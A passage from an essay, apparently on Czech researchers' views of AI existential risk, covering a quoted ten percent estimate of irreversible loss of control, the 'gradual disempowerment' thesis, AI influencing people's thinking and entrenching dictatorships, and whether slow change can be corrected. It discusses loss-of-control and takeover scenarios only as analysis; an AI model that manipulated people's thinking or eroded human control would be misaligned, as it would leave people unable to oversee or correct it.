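History supports him better than that episode does, because people have given up dangerous technologies before. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, and from 1987 they phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies were making money from them. But the ozone treaty covered a short list of chemicals that industry could replace, and scientists could measure the hole. The benefits of AI come early and keep growing, while experts disagree about whether the worst danger exists at all. In Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni* (2026) ("If a psychopathic AI emerges,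 we are all in trouble"), Romportl said that some people at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of an irreversible loss of control within the next decade at ten percent, and that such estimates had been around in the field for a long time. A government looking for a reason to wait could easily point out that this figure is a judgement, not a measurement.

Jan Kulveit, a Czech researcher at Charles University in Prague, doubts that people will necessarily recognise the point at which they need to stop before they pass it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Raymond Douglas and others, argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers, and culture has needed people to make it. As AI takes over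 these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. Each replacement may look sensible, since a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them. The effects also spread from the economy to politics, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on persuading governments not to regulate it. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may have lost the bargaining power to do so.

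Mařík came close to this idea in 2018 when he spoke of machines "gradually" replacing us, but he still proposed stopping at a limit. According to CTU, Pěchouček worries most about a similar loss in individuals, who may become unable to make their own decisions. CTU reported in July 2026 that he also warns about how well programs like ChatGPT can influence people's thinking. If he and Kulveit are both right, people could lose the habit of making decisions while institutions stop needing them to.

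Romportl also told Impuls that totalitarian regimes used to suffer from their inability to innovate, but that AI can now make up for this weakness and could keep such a regime in power permanently. This would be an existential catastrophe under the definition above even if nobody died, and it could happen even if the AI did only what a dictator told it to. Mařík feared something like this when he agreed that people could lose their free society because of AI, though he didn't connect it with the survival of humanity.

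The best reply to Kulveit and his co-authors is that a slow process leaves time to correct it. Voters can tax companies that replace their workers, courts can require human judges to hear cases, and people can use AI itself to find out what their governments are doing. This is a good reason to prefer gradual change to a sudden takeover, and it is the most plausible form of Mařík's trust in human choice. But correction is possible only while voters and courts still have enough power for their decisions to be carried out. Mařík thought the danger would have to become enormous before people stopped, and voters and courts would have to act well before then.
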